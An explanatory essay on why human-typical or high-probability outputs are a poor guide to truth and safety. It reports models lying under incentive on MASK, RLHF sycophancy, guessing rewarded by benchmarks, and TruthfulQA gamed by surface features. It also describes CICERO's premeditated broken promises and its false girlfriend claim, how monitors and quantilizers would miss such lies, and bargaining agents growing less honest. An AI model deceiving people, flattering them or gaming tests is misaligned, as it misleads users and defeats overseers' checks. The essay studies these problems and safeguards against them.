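People seldom write that a smashed mirror breaks, because every reader knows it. When they write about smashing mirrors, they often mention the superstition that it brings seven years of bad luck, and they nearly always word it the same way. Suppose a base model gives the superstition a probability of 40% and divides the other 60% equally among twelve true answers, such as that you may cut yourself or will have to sweep up. A true answer is then more likely than a false one overall, but each true answer has a probability of only 5%. GPT-3 always took the most probable next token in this test,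 so it would probably give the superstition every time.

The superstition has a surprisal of 1.3 bits, and each true answer has a surprisal of 4.3 bits. A monitor that flagged the less probable answers would therefore flag the true ones.

Believing that a broken mirror brings bad luck does little harm. GPT-3 also answered that coughing can help stop a heart attack, and someone who believes that may cough instead of calling an ambulance.

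### What became of the benchmark

The link between size and falsehood has not lasted. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators published *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, which introduced a version with two choices per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human level. Even base models now seemed to improve with size, though they still scored well below chat models of similar general ability. The creators attribute that gap to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, but they don't explain why base models improved. Larger ones may be better at recognising when a question calls for a correction, or the benchmark may have been in their training data.

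Writing an answer is harder for a model than choosing one. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that an ordinary instruction-tuned model scored 61.1% on the combined measure of truth and informativeness. Training on some of the benchmark's questions raised the score by 7.5 points, compared with one point for training on other data. The top score on LLM Stats' public *TruthfulQA* leaderboard is 77.5%, from Phi-3.5-MoE, an older model. Developers of the strongest models have probably stopped reporting their scores.

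A model can also beat chance on the multiple-choice versions without knowing the facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions, which is why the creators replaced it. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then found that six surface features, such as length and the number of negations, were enough to identify the true answer in the replacement 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's web summary, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about misconceptions, where the truth is often "No", but a model could score well by preferring denials. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 pairs in which the six features are barely better than guessing.

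No single test has taken TruthfulQA's place. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages scores from four tests of factual accuracy and keeps some of its prompts private so that developers can't train on them. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts points for wrong guesses. Neither focuses on popular misconceptions, but *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) points out that a model can avoid those and still invent facts.

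### False statements from models with accurate information

TruthfulQA can't distinguish a model that has the facts wrong from one that has them right but writes something false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *The MASK Benchmark*. For each of 1,500 examples, they give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement on behalf of a company with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact neutrally at least three times. If the neutral answers agree, they treat that answer as the model's belief and count the earlier statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

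Among ten prominent models of the time, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to give more accurate neutral answers (rank correlation 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). This doesn't show that more computing power causes lying, since developers also differ in how they train their models. The researchers' labels matched the automated scoring on 86.4% of a sample, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models may behave differently.

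The prompts explain much of this. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt that MASK uses, including half-finished drafts that already contain falsehoods and requests for made-up statistics. A draft full of falsehoods will probably continue with more of them, and a press officer with something to hide will often deny it. False text is therefore the ordinary continuation of these prompts, even for a model that gives the right answer when asked directly.

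### Rewarding agreement

Post-training reduces some common falsehoods, but it can make others typical. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model can learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

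*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested this on the comparisons behind one such reward model. The researchers described each pair of answers by 23 features and fitted a statistical model to people's choices. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices left out of the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model did. All else equal, people favoured the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

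*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Suppose 30% of a base model's answers endorse a user's mistake, but 50% of the tenth with the highest rewards do. A quantilizer that picks at random from that tenth endorses the mistake half the time, even though the base model could have given any of its answers.

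Other studies find a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of comparisons and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. The largest differences often came where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. In the data used for *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), when exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Models trained on these data still became more sycophantic. The signal seems to be weak in each example but spread across many, so removing the obvious flattery from the data would not eliminate it.

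If a trusted earlier policy is the reference distribution and tends to agree with users' mistakes, a new version that corrects those mistakes will look unusual.

### Rewarding guesses

A model can also state falsehoods that nobody has written before. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that such errors would arise even if the training text contained no false statements.

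Their proof uses the base model's probabilities as a test of truth. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible false ones. The test draws half its statements from the training distribution, which contains only valid ones, and half at random from E. It classes a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If m is the share that this test gets wrong, the share of the model's own outputs that are false is at least

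2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The second term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The third, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are off at the threshold, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. When both terms are small and the threshold misclassifies 10% of statements, about 20% or more of what the model generates will be false.

Birthdays are hard to predict because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, every date has a probability of about 1/365, or a surprisal of 8.5 bits. The true date is as improbable as any other, so if the model names a date, it will almost certainly be wrong.

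A language model could answer "I don't know", but most tests discourage that. Guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 90% confident, and subtracting nine points for a mistake. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, on average.

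*Jais 3* (2026), which introduces a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that in a recent factual test, two of three frontier models still guessed on nearly all the questions they couldn't answer correctly. The paper's own models mostly abstained, so guessing is avoidable.

### How often people lie

A reference distribution built from human behaviour would include deliberate lies as well as mistakes. *A few prolific liars in Japan* describes a 1996 study by DePaulo and colleagues in which people recorded their lies in diaries. College students reported 1.96 lies a day and other participants 0.97. Among Japanese students who kept similar diaries for a week, men reported 1.57 lies a day and women 1.96.

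Few people lie at these average rates. In the survey reported in *Lie prevalence, lie characteristics and strategies of self-reported good liars*, participants had told an average of 1.61 lies in the past 24 hours, but 39% had told none and six people had told 38.5% of the lies. *Pathological Lying* uses a method from Serota and Levine to separate frequent liars from everyone else. Those who told up to two lies averaged 0.66, and those who told three or more averaged 7.51. A system that imitated the average would therefore lie more often than most people.

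The totals also depend on the method. The diary averages range from 7 to 14 lies a week, while *From vulnerability to duplicity* found 2.89 white lies and 0.69 big lies a day, or about 25 a week. (The people in Bear and Knobe's study guessed 24.) All of these figures depend on liars noticing, remembering and admitting their lies. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, the number of big lies people reported correlated only weakly (0.149) with how much they cheated on a word puzzle. Cheating on a puzzle is not the same as lying to a friend, so the reports may be more accurate than this correlation suggests. They seem good enough to show that lying is common and unevenly spread, but not to determine the rate.

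MASK's percentages can't be set beside these rates, because every MASK prompt supplies a reason to lie.

### Choosing better speakers

One could object that an answer's probability should be judged by what an honest expert would say rather than what people in general would say. A cardiologist is very unlikely to recommend coughing as a treatment for a heart attack, so by that standard the dangerous answer is improbable and the right one is typical.

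Lin and colleagues tried a simple version by prompting the largest GPT-3 to be truthful. True answers rose from 20.4% to 58.1%, and false but informative ones fell from about 79% to 42%. But answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so the prompt mostly replaced false answers with uninformative ones. Post-training has since done much better, so the reply seems largely right for common misconceptions.

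Training on accurate text does less to prevent invented facts. Kalai and colleagues already assume a training text without errors, as perfectly honest and expert speakers would write. Such people usually state a birthday only when they know it, so a model that imitates them learns to complete the sentence with a date, whether or not it has learned the right one. The model needs to imitate how they decide when to speak, but that decision depends on what the model itself has learned, which their texts can't show.

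Someone also has to identify the honest experts. Asking people how often they lie would be a poor way to do this, given the correlation of 0.149. Expert opinion also changes. For centuries, a reference built from respected physicians' advice would have made bloodletting typical. Even in TruthfulQA, where the answers come with published sources, an outside checker disagreed with 7 of a sample of 100, though Lin and colleagues suspect the checker was mistaken about some of these. *Truthful AI*, a 2021 proposal for developing and governing AI that doesn't lie, treats the choice of such standards as a matter for institutions as well as engineers.

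Whoever chooses the speakers whose text serves as the reference is acting as the evaluator, and probability only reflects that choice. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as a statement that belongs to the chosen source of text. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it makes a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. A correct new proof would also count as a hallucination, even if the reference text came from excellent mathematicians.

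Honesty and expertise may also conflict. The board game Diplomacy is based on negotiation and its rules permit lying, so a reference built from the strongest players would include their deceptions.

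## Deception by an AI trained to play Diplomacy like people

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe on the eve of the First World War. Seven players command armies and fleets and compete for 34 regions called supply centres. Anyone who holds 18 wins outright. On each turn the players negotiate in private, two at a time, and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit that attacks alone seldom succeeds, because equal forces block each other, so players need one another's support. They get it by making promises, which the rules don't oblige anyone to keep. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting lies in the game, describes deception as crucial to winning.

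In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called CICERO in an online Diplomacy league. Its developers made it play like a person because, in a game of alliances, an agent that has only played copies of itself may learn conventions that human allies don't share. A Go program can learn by playing itself, because a strategy that no opponent can beat works against everyone. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that an agent trained by self-play had done badly against people even without conversation. CICERO therefore planned its orders with an algorithm that penalises departures from a policy learned from human games, and wrote its messages with a language model trained on human players' conversations.

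### How piKL works

The planning algorithm, piKL, comes from the same work by Jacob and colleagues as the chess and Go experiments. It assumes that each player wants to maximise

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π‖τ).

This KL penalty has the same form as the one in the AlphaGo example. Here u(π) is the expected score of the player's policy π, given how the others play. The reference τ, called the anchor policy, imitates people.

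Since everyone moves at once, the best orders for one player depend on what the others choose. piKL deals with this by repetition:

1. It draws up a short list of plausible orders for each player, mostly ones that people would be likely to give.
2. For each set of orders a on a player's list, it calculates Q(a), the average score those orders would have earned against the others' choices so far.
3. It gives each set a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), draws one, and returns to step 2.

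The result is the average of these policies over all the rounds. Jacob and colleagues prove that the process settles into an equilibrium, where no player could do better on the penalised measure.

In the formula, λ is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds of choosing the better orders by e, or about 2.7. Suppose that people in some position keep a promise four times in five, and that breaking it would add 0.05 to a player's expected score, where 1 is the maximum. With λ at 1, the chance of betrayal rises only from 20% to 21%. With λ at 0.1 it rises to 29%, and with λ at 0.01 to 97%. If keeping the promise gave the higher expected score, a small λ would make the player keep it almost every time. A larger λ gives more weight to people's habits relative to expected score, but the formula has no term for honesty.

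Jacob and colleagues tested piKL in a version of Diplomacy without conversation. They measured how well each agent predicted the orders in 226 human games, then had it play 700 games against six copies of the imitating policy. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the λ = 0.001 version came first with an average score of 32.9%, against 31.3% for a search agent with no penalty and 7.9% for pure imitation. A mild pull towards human play seems to have helped the agent win, probably by helping it predict the other players.

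There is also a proven limit on how far the policy can stray. In the long run, its KL divergence from the anchor is at most D/λ, where D is the highest possible reward. If scores run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats, which would let the policy always choose a set of orders that people would choose once in 22,000 times. If λ is 0.001, the limit is 1,000 nats, which is too high to restrict the policy in practice.

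### What the penalty covered in CICERO

CICERO used piKL to predict what the other players would do. It also used piKL during the self-play training that taught it to evaluate positions. For its own orders it took the set with the highest value of

u(a) + λ · log τ(a), with λ = 0.003.

This is the same penalty applied to a single choice, because a policy that always gives orders a has a KL divergence of −log τ(a) from the anchor. In the example above, the penalty is larger for betrayal than for keeping the promise by 0.003 · ln 4, or about 0.004. CICERO would therefore break the promise if that raised its expected score by more than 0.4 percentage points. For comparison, an average player scores 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues note that even this small λ made CICERO prefer orders consistent with its messages when choosing among orders of similar value.

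The penalty didn't apply to the messages, which came from a 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained to predict the roughly 12.9 million messages people wrote in 40,408 games. The planner controlled this model by giving it an intent, which consisted of the orders CICERO planned for itself and those it sought from the recipient. CICERO considered seeking only orders that were at least a tenth as likely as the most likely ones, both in its forecast of the recipient's orders and in a model of what people discuss. It then picked the ones that helped it most.

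CICERO played 40 games against 82 human opponents between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the points, more than double their 12.4% average, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

### Meta's attempt to make it honest

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did this mainly through the intent. In training, they labelled each human message with the orders it implied, which a separate model inferred from the conversation. The orders the player actually gave would have been a poor label, because the message might have been a lie.

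The researchers trained that labelling model on a "truthful" subset of the games. They scored each turn by how likely a player was to open the next one with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This filter improved the labels, but the dialogue model still learned from the liars' messages. During play, CICERO gave the dialogue model its real planned orders, so that the model would write what a person might write when discussing those orders.

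A further filter discarded messages that made CICERO's planned orders seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, 20 of which didn't match the plan, it caught 65% of the mismatches and discarded 24% of the other messages.

These measures left room for deception. CICERO revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise could match the plan when it was sent but no longer match it a minute later. The planner worked out orders only for the current turn, so what CICERO wrote about future turns relied on a model that imitated people. When candidate messages differed enough in their effect on CICERO's expected score, another filter removed the worst three of eight, which helped keep CICERO from warning a player it was about to attack.

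Bakhtin and colleagues had also found that an honest message about a hostile plan could take the dialogue model outside its training data. They write that in such situations "humans may rarely communicate their intent honestly", so the honest message was improbable relative to human play.

### Broken promises and a girlfriend

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute Meta's description of CICERO in *AI Deception*, a survey published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth, which doesn't require an AI system to have beliefs or intentions. They found several cases of deception in transcripts of CICERO's games.

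In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

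Park and colleagues call CICERO's promise to England about the North Sea premeditated, because CICERO had already made its plan with Germany. That rules out an honest promise followed by a change of mind. It doesn't quite show that CICERO planned the lie, since a promise about a later turn could have come from the part of the system that imitated people. The promise misled England either way, which is enough to meet their definition of deception.

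CICERO also told a lie that had nothing to do with strategy. Its servers failed for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The dialogue model tended to invent a personal life because players in the training data often chat about theirs. Bakhtin and colleagues knew this and had blocked about a hundred words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce it. The same reply from a person who had been away for ten minutes might well have been true.

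In Scimex's *Byte-size lies*, a press release about the survey, Park says that AI deception generally arises because it turned out to be the best way to perform well at the training task. This fits the betrayals, because CICERO chose its orders to raise its score. But it poorly explains CICERO's claim about a girlfriend, since the reinforcement learning involved no conversation and the dialogue model had learned only to predict what people write.

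The forum post *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that Meta's article mentioned none of these deceptions, but the article admits that CICERO sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. Both descriptions could be accurate, since "largely honest" allows for some lies, and Park and colleagues chose striking examples without estimating how common they were.

### How often CICERO broke its word

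Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) made that estimate in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games in which people played alongside several copies of CICERO and knew that a computer was taking part. A program extracted the moves each message committed its sender to and compared them with the sender's final orders.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments |
|---|---|---|
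| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 0.76% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 0.57% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 1.5% |

CICERO broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people broke commitments to one another. But it also wrote about twice as many messages per game as a human player did, so the numbers of broken commitments per player per game were nearly equal, at 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people.

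The figures are rough. In a check, only 51% of the commitments that the program flagged as broken had actually been broken, and it missed 29% of the broken ones. It also couldn't detect a false promise of alliance, because it looked only at specific moves. If these errors affect both kinds of player equally, they matter less for the comparison between them than for the rates.

People had the opposite impression, marking 14.4% of CICERO's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions are weak evidence, because players marked 45 of their own messages to other people as lies and the recipients spotted only five.

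CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, apparently without needing to deceive anyone very skilfully. It persuaded people to change their moves in 10.9% of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. In games among copies of CICERO, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, and the most useful form of communication added about 0.2 compared with random messages. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO knows what moves to make but "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

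### Why human-likeness didn't prevent it

By these measurements, CICERO deceived people no more often than other players did, so it met the standard set by a human reference. A monitor looking for behaviour unusual among Diplomacy players would have had little reason to flag its betrayals. A limit like Taylor's would not have helped much either. If people break a commitment in 1.5% of their messages, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could break one in every message without violating its guarantee.

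CICERO's training explicitly aimed for human-like behaviour, and lying is an ordinary part of Diplomacy. The push towards honesty came from extra measures that tied CICERO's messages to its plans, and these sometimes moved it away from what people would have written.

*Should I Trust You?* instead uses CICERO's reward model, which estimates what a set of moves is worth to each player, to flag proposals that are likely to be deceptive. A proposal looks suspicious if the player making it would gain at the listener's expense. This test needs a way to evaluate moves, and it can flag a lie no matter how common the lie is.

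### Whether a lie in a game harms anyone

Misleading people usually harms them, but people who play Diplomacy have agreed to be misled. They expect others to deceive them and try to do the same, much as poker players accept bluffing. CICERO's betrayals therefore seem to have harmed nobody in any way that matters outside the game.

CICERO's claim to have a girlfriend is harder to judge. Players accept that opponents may lie about their plans, but it isn't obvious that they also accept lies about whether an opponent is human. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta revealed which player had been CICERO only after the league experiment ended. Even so, it is hard to identify any harm to players beyond losing a game.

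The case shows what a human reference permits, though it doesn't show that harm occurred. Neither piKL nor imitation depends on the stakes being low. A system trained the same way on records of people selling used cars would learn to hide faults about as often as those sellers do. That might be much less often than Diplomacy players lie, since sellers have to worry about fraud laws and returning customers. Bakhtin and colleagues mention defrauding someone of money as a possible misuse of their method.

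### Negotiations with real stakes

AI agents now bargain over real goods. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that other large buyers, including Boeing and BP, use similar services. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents based on its Claude models traded employees' belongings without needing anyone to approve the deals. Anthropic ran the market four times, and the deals from one run were carried out. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, more capable agents got higher prices when selling and lower prices when buying than weaker ones did. Better prices aren't evidence of deception, since a good negotiator can get them honestly.

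*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) simulated bargaining between language models that each lacked some of the facts, and used a separate model with complete information to judge their honesty. Training an agent to get better deals made it better at bargaining but less honest. When both sides trained together, they came to bargain aggressively, which favoured the seller and left the two sides worse off in total than before training.

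This result supports staying close to a reference. The agents became less honest as training moved them away from their starting point, so a KL penalty might have preserved some of their honesty. But they started as language models not yet trained to bargain, whereas CICERO was kept close to the way people play Diplomacy, a game in which players betray each other.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which also simulated sales, found that people represented by a weaker agent would lose significant sums to those with a stronger one, and warned that model errors could become real losses. Like the other works, it doesn't measure how often agents deceive people in deals over real money. Measuring that would be harder than measuring deception in Diplomacy, where players see one another's orders at the end of each turn. A supplier bargaining with a company's agent sees the messages and the final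 price, but not the most the company would have paid.

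## Dangerous instructions in ordinary prose

CICERO's lies were typical of Diplomacy players and did little damage outside the game. But an equally typical answer can help someone injure people, even if it is true.

Bleach labels warn against mixing bleach with ammonia because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Cleaning guides and forum posts repeat the warning in much the same words. A base model trained on such text will give "ammonia" a high probability after "never mix bleach with". If someone asks what happens when bleach and ammonia mix, the model will give a high probability to answers that mention toxic gas. Such an answer may keep a reader from poisoning himself by accident, but it may also give someone an idea for hurting others. A false answer, such as that the two make a stronger cleaner, would be less probable and would likely injure more people.

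More technical hazards rarely come up in everyday text, but textbooks and manuals describe them plainly because their readers need to know them. Suppose a question about some hazard appears in one document in a million, and a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% once the question is asked. The question has a surprisal of about 20 bits and the answer only 1 bit. A monitor that scores replies given their prompts would measure only the 1 bit. Scoring the questions as well would flag every rare subject, including harmless ones such as medieval beekeeping. Filters for improbable text generally catch garbled input but miss plainly worded requests.

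O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how probable such answers are in *Deep Ignorance*. They used 1,076 questions from WMDP-Bio, a test of biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. For each question, they took whichever of the four answers a model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Their own small model was right 36% of the time, and Tulu-3 8B, a model of similar size with much more training, was right 50%. Small models therefore often give a wrong answer the highest probability, but this seems to happen less often as models learn more.

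### What the harm depends on

The harm an answer does depends on who asks, what they intend, how much the answer adds to what they could already find, and how severe the outcome could be. The expected harm is roughly the chance that the asker means harm, times how much the answer raises their chance of success, times the number of people they would hurt.

Suppose one person in 10,000 who asks about bleach and ammonia wants to hurt somebody. The warning is already on the bottle, so the answer raises that person's chance of success by only 1 in 1,000. If a successful attack has one victim, the expected harm is one victim per 10 million answers. For a hypothetical weapon that could kill a million people, suppose only one asker in a million intends harm and the answer again adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of success. The expected harm is one death per 1,000 answers. That is 10,000 times as much,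 even though the asker is a hundred times less likely to be malicious and both answers could have a surprisal of 1 bit.

The estimate leaves out the benefit, which is large for the bleach question because most people who ask it presumably want to avoid an accident. It also assumes that the answer's contribution is known, though this is often the hardest part to judge. O'Brien and colleagues expect a model with a search tool to add little when the person could use the same search. But a model might still help by explaining the results.

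Developers can rarely check who is asking or why. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological questions, describes two common policies. Some developers make their models refuse questions about broad areas of biology, which blocks useful research, while others permit more and risk giving out information that people could misuse.

### Judging conversations by their content

One alternative to measuring probability is to train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic built one for nuclear topics with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), it was 96% accurate in testing.

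Suppose the classifier misjudges 4% of harmful conversations and 4% of harmless ones, and that 100 conversations in 100,000 are harmful, as in the example of the monitor that flagged improbable outputs. The classifier would catch 96 of the 100, where that monitor caught 10. But it would also flag 3,996 harmless conversations, so only about 2% of what it flagged would be harmful. It may also be less accurate in use than in testing because, as Anthropic found, real conversations often fall into grey areas that are hard to reproduce in synthetic test data.

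### Removing hazardous text from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning hazardous facts. O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of the same 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They had another language model list 6,178 technical terms from scientific papers on the hazardous subjects. Their filter flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms.

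In the strictest version, they removed everything the filter flagged. In another, they removed only the flagged documents that a classifier rated hazardous during the final stage of training, which used more scientific text. The table gives the share of documents removed in the main and final stages, and the share of questions each model answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on both hazard tests.

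| Filter | Removed (main, final) | Hazard questions, choices shown | Hazard questions, choices hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | 8.4%, 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in final stage | 8.4%, 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

With the choices hidden, the strictly filtered model did no better than guessing, as correct hazardous answers were no longer more likely to rank first than wrong ones. With the choices shown, both filtered models stayed about ten points above chance, perhaps because they could still rule out some wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

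General ability hardly changed. The higher average in the last row comes mostly from one test, which involves predicting a passage's final word, so it is weak evidence that filtering helped. The models were small and had modest scores, so damage to more advanced abilities might not have shown up. The filter may also look more effective than it is, because its word list came from a collection that included papers that the test questions were based on.

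Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to score how harmful each training document was and removed those above a threshold. They covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removes a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. They saw no significant drop on their tests of prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. They don't report what share of the text they removed, so we can't compare their filter with that of O'Brien and colleagues on how much text is lost.

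The effect of filtering training data may grow with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to using about 1/30 of the computing power. Filtering tokens also slightly reduced performance in biology, the nearest neighbouring subject. The largest model was still far smaller than commercial ones, so it is uncertain how far the trend continues.

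### A reference distribution that reflects a judgement

Removing training text judged hazardous changes the reference distribution. The unfiltered model estimates how people write about everything in the original text, while the filtered model estimates how they write about what remains. Choosing honest experts as the speakers for a reference has a similar effect. Hazardous answers become less probable, so low probability becomes a better sign of hazard, but only because somebody identified the hazard first.

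An experiment by Rathi and Radford suggests how a model's unfamiliarity with a subject could be useful. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. They suggest this was because it only had to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. But the models trained on filtered data struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so unfamiliarity gives little control within a subject.

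*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), by contrast, argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, and reports that models refuse more precisely when they retain more knowledge of the hazardous subject. Its method marks hazardous sentences in the training text instead of removing them. The two results are probably compatible. A model can refuse all medical questions by detecting that the subject is unfamiliar, but it needs some knowledge of a subject to separate dangerous questions from useful ones. Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since deleting every page about mixing bleach with ammonia would delete the warnings too.

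Chen and colleagues tested two approaches to detecting harmful documents, both of which require someone to decide what counts as harmful. In the first, they wrote down what counted as harmful and trained a classifier on labelled examples. The second was based on probability and compared how well two models predicted a document, one an ordinary model and the other specialised in harmful material. If the specialised model predicted the document much better, the method labelled it harmful. This is a likelihood-ratio test of the kind used to detect unfamiliar data, except that one of the two distributions comes from documents that people had already judged harmful. It scored lower than their two best classifiers, neither of which used such a comparison.

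The classifier with the best score on synthetic documents was a large model given written instructions. In actual training, adding it as a second check left the trained model with slightly more hazardous knowledge than no filtering did. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents were unlike real ones and that harm is too nuanced to define in simple instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. On a labelled test set that included web pages, their word list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even with the classifier, the filter removed a report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting his code. They haven't released the documents they removed, presumably because the collection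 could help someone looking for hazards, as Urbina and colleagues' toxicity predictor could. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends filtering as a way to limit dual-use knowledge, which has both good and bad uses, but warns that experiments with filtering are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results.

Filtering training data seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against hazardous facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model learns a technical fact from a small set of documents, whereas it needs no precise knowledge to adopt an insulting tone. They also propose that a company could train its model on filtered text and then let it consult a restricted library only when helping someone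 the company trusts.

### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Companies have usually trained models to refuse harmful requests and comply with the rest. This requires a guess about what the user intends, which a single message often doesn't reveal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a different method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, one score, s, measures how well an answer complies with a written safety policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

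r = h · s

Suppose a detailed answer to a dual-use question is very helpful (0.9) but clearly violates the policy (0), so its reward is 0. A general overview that is less helpful (0.6) but fully compliant (1) gets 0.6, and a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 gets 0.1. Training therefore favours the overview. Neither the helpfulness score nor the compliance score depends on how probable the answer is.

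Even when the two scores are multiplied, high helpfulness can partly make up for low compliance. A borderline answer with helpfulness 0.9 and compliance 0.5 scores 0.45, which is less than the overview but more than a fully compliant answer with helpfulness 0.4. An answer with zero compliance scores zero, however helpful it is.

The test in the policy for illicit behaviour is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier. The policy allows general information that would not do so, unless the user has stated an intention to hurt someone.

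Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they had learned to refuse or to give safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a language model grade the answers. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use questions safer and slightly more helpful. GPT-5's reasoning version gave safe answers to dual-use questions 9 percentage points more often than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, but those two models also differed in many other ways.

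In the controlled comparison on 620 prompts related to biological risk, the new method matched refusal training on safety and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. Among the production models' answers that were graded unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

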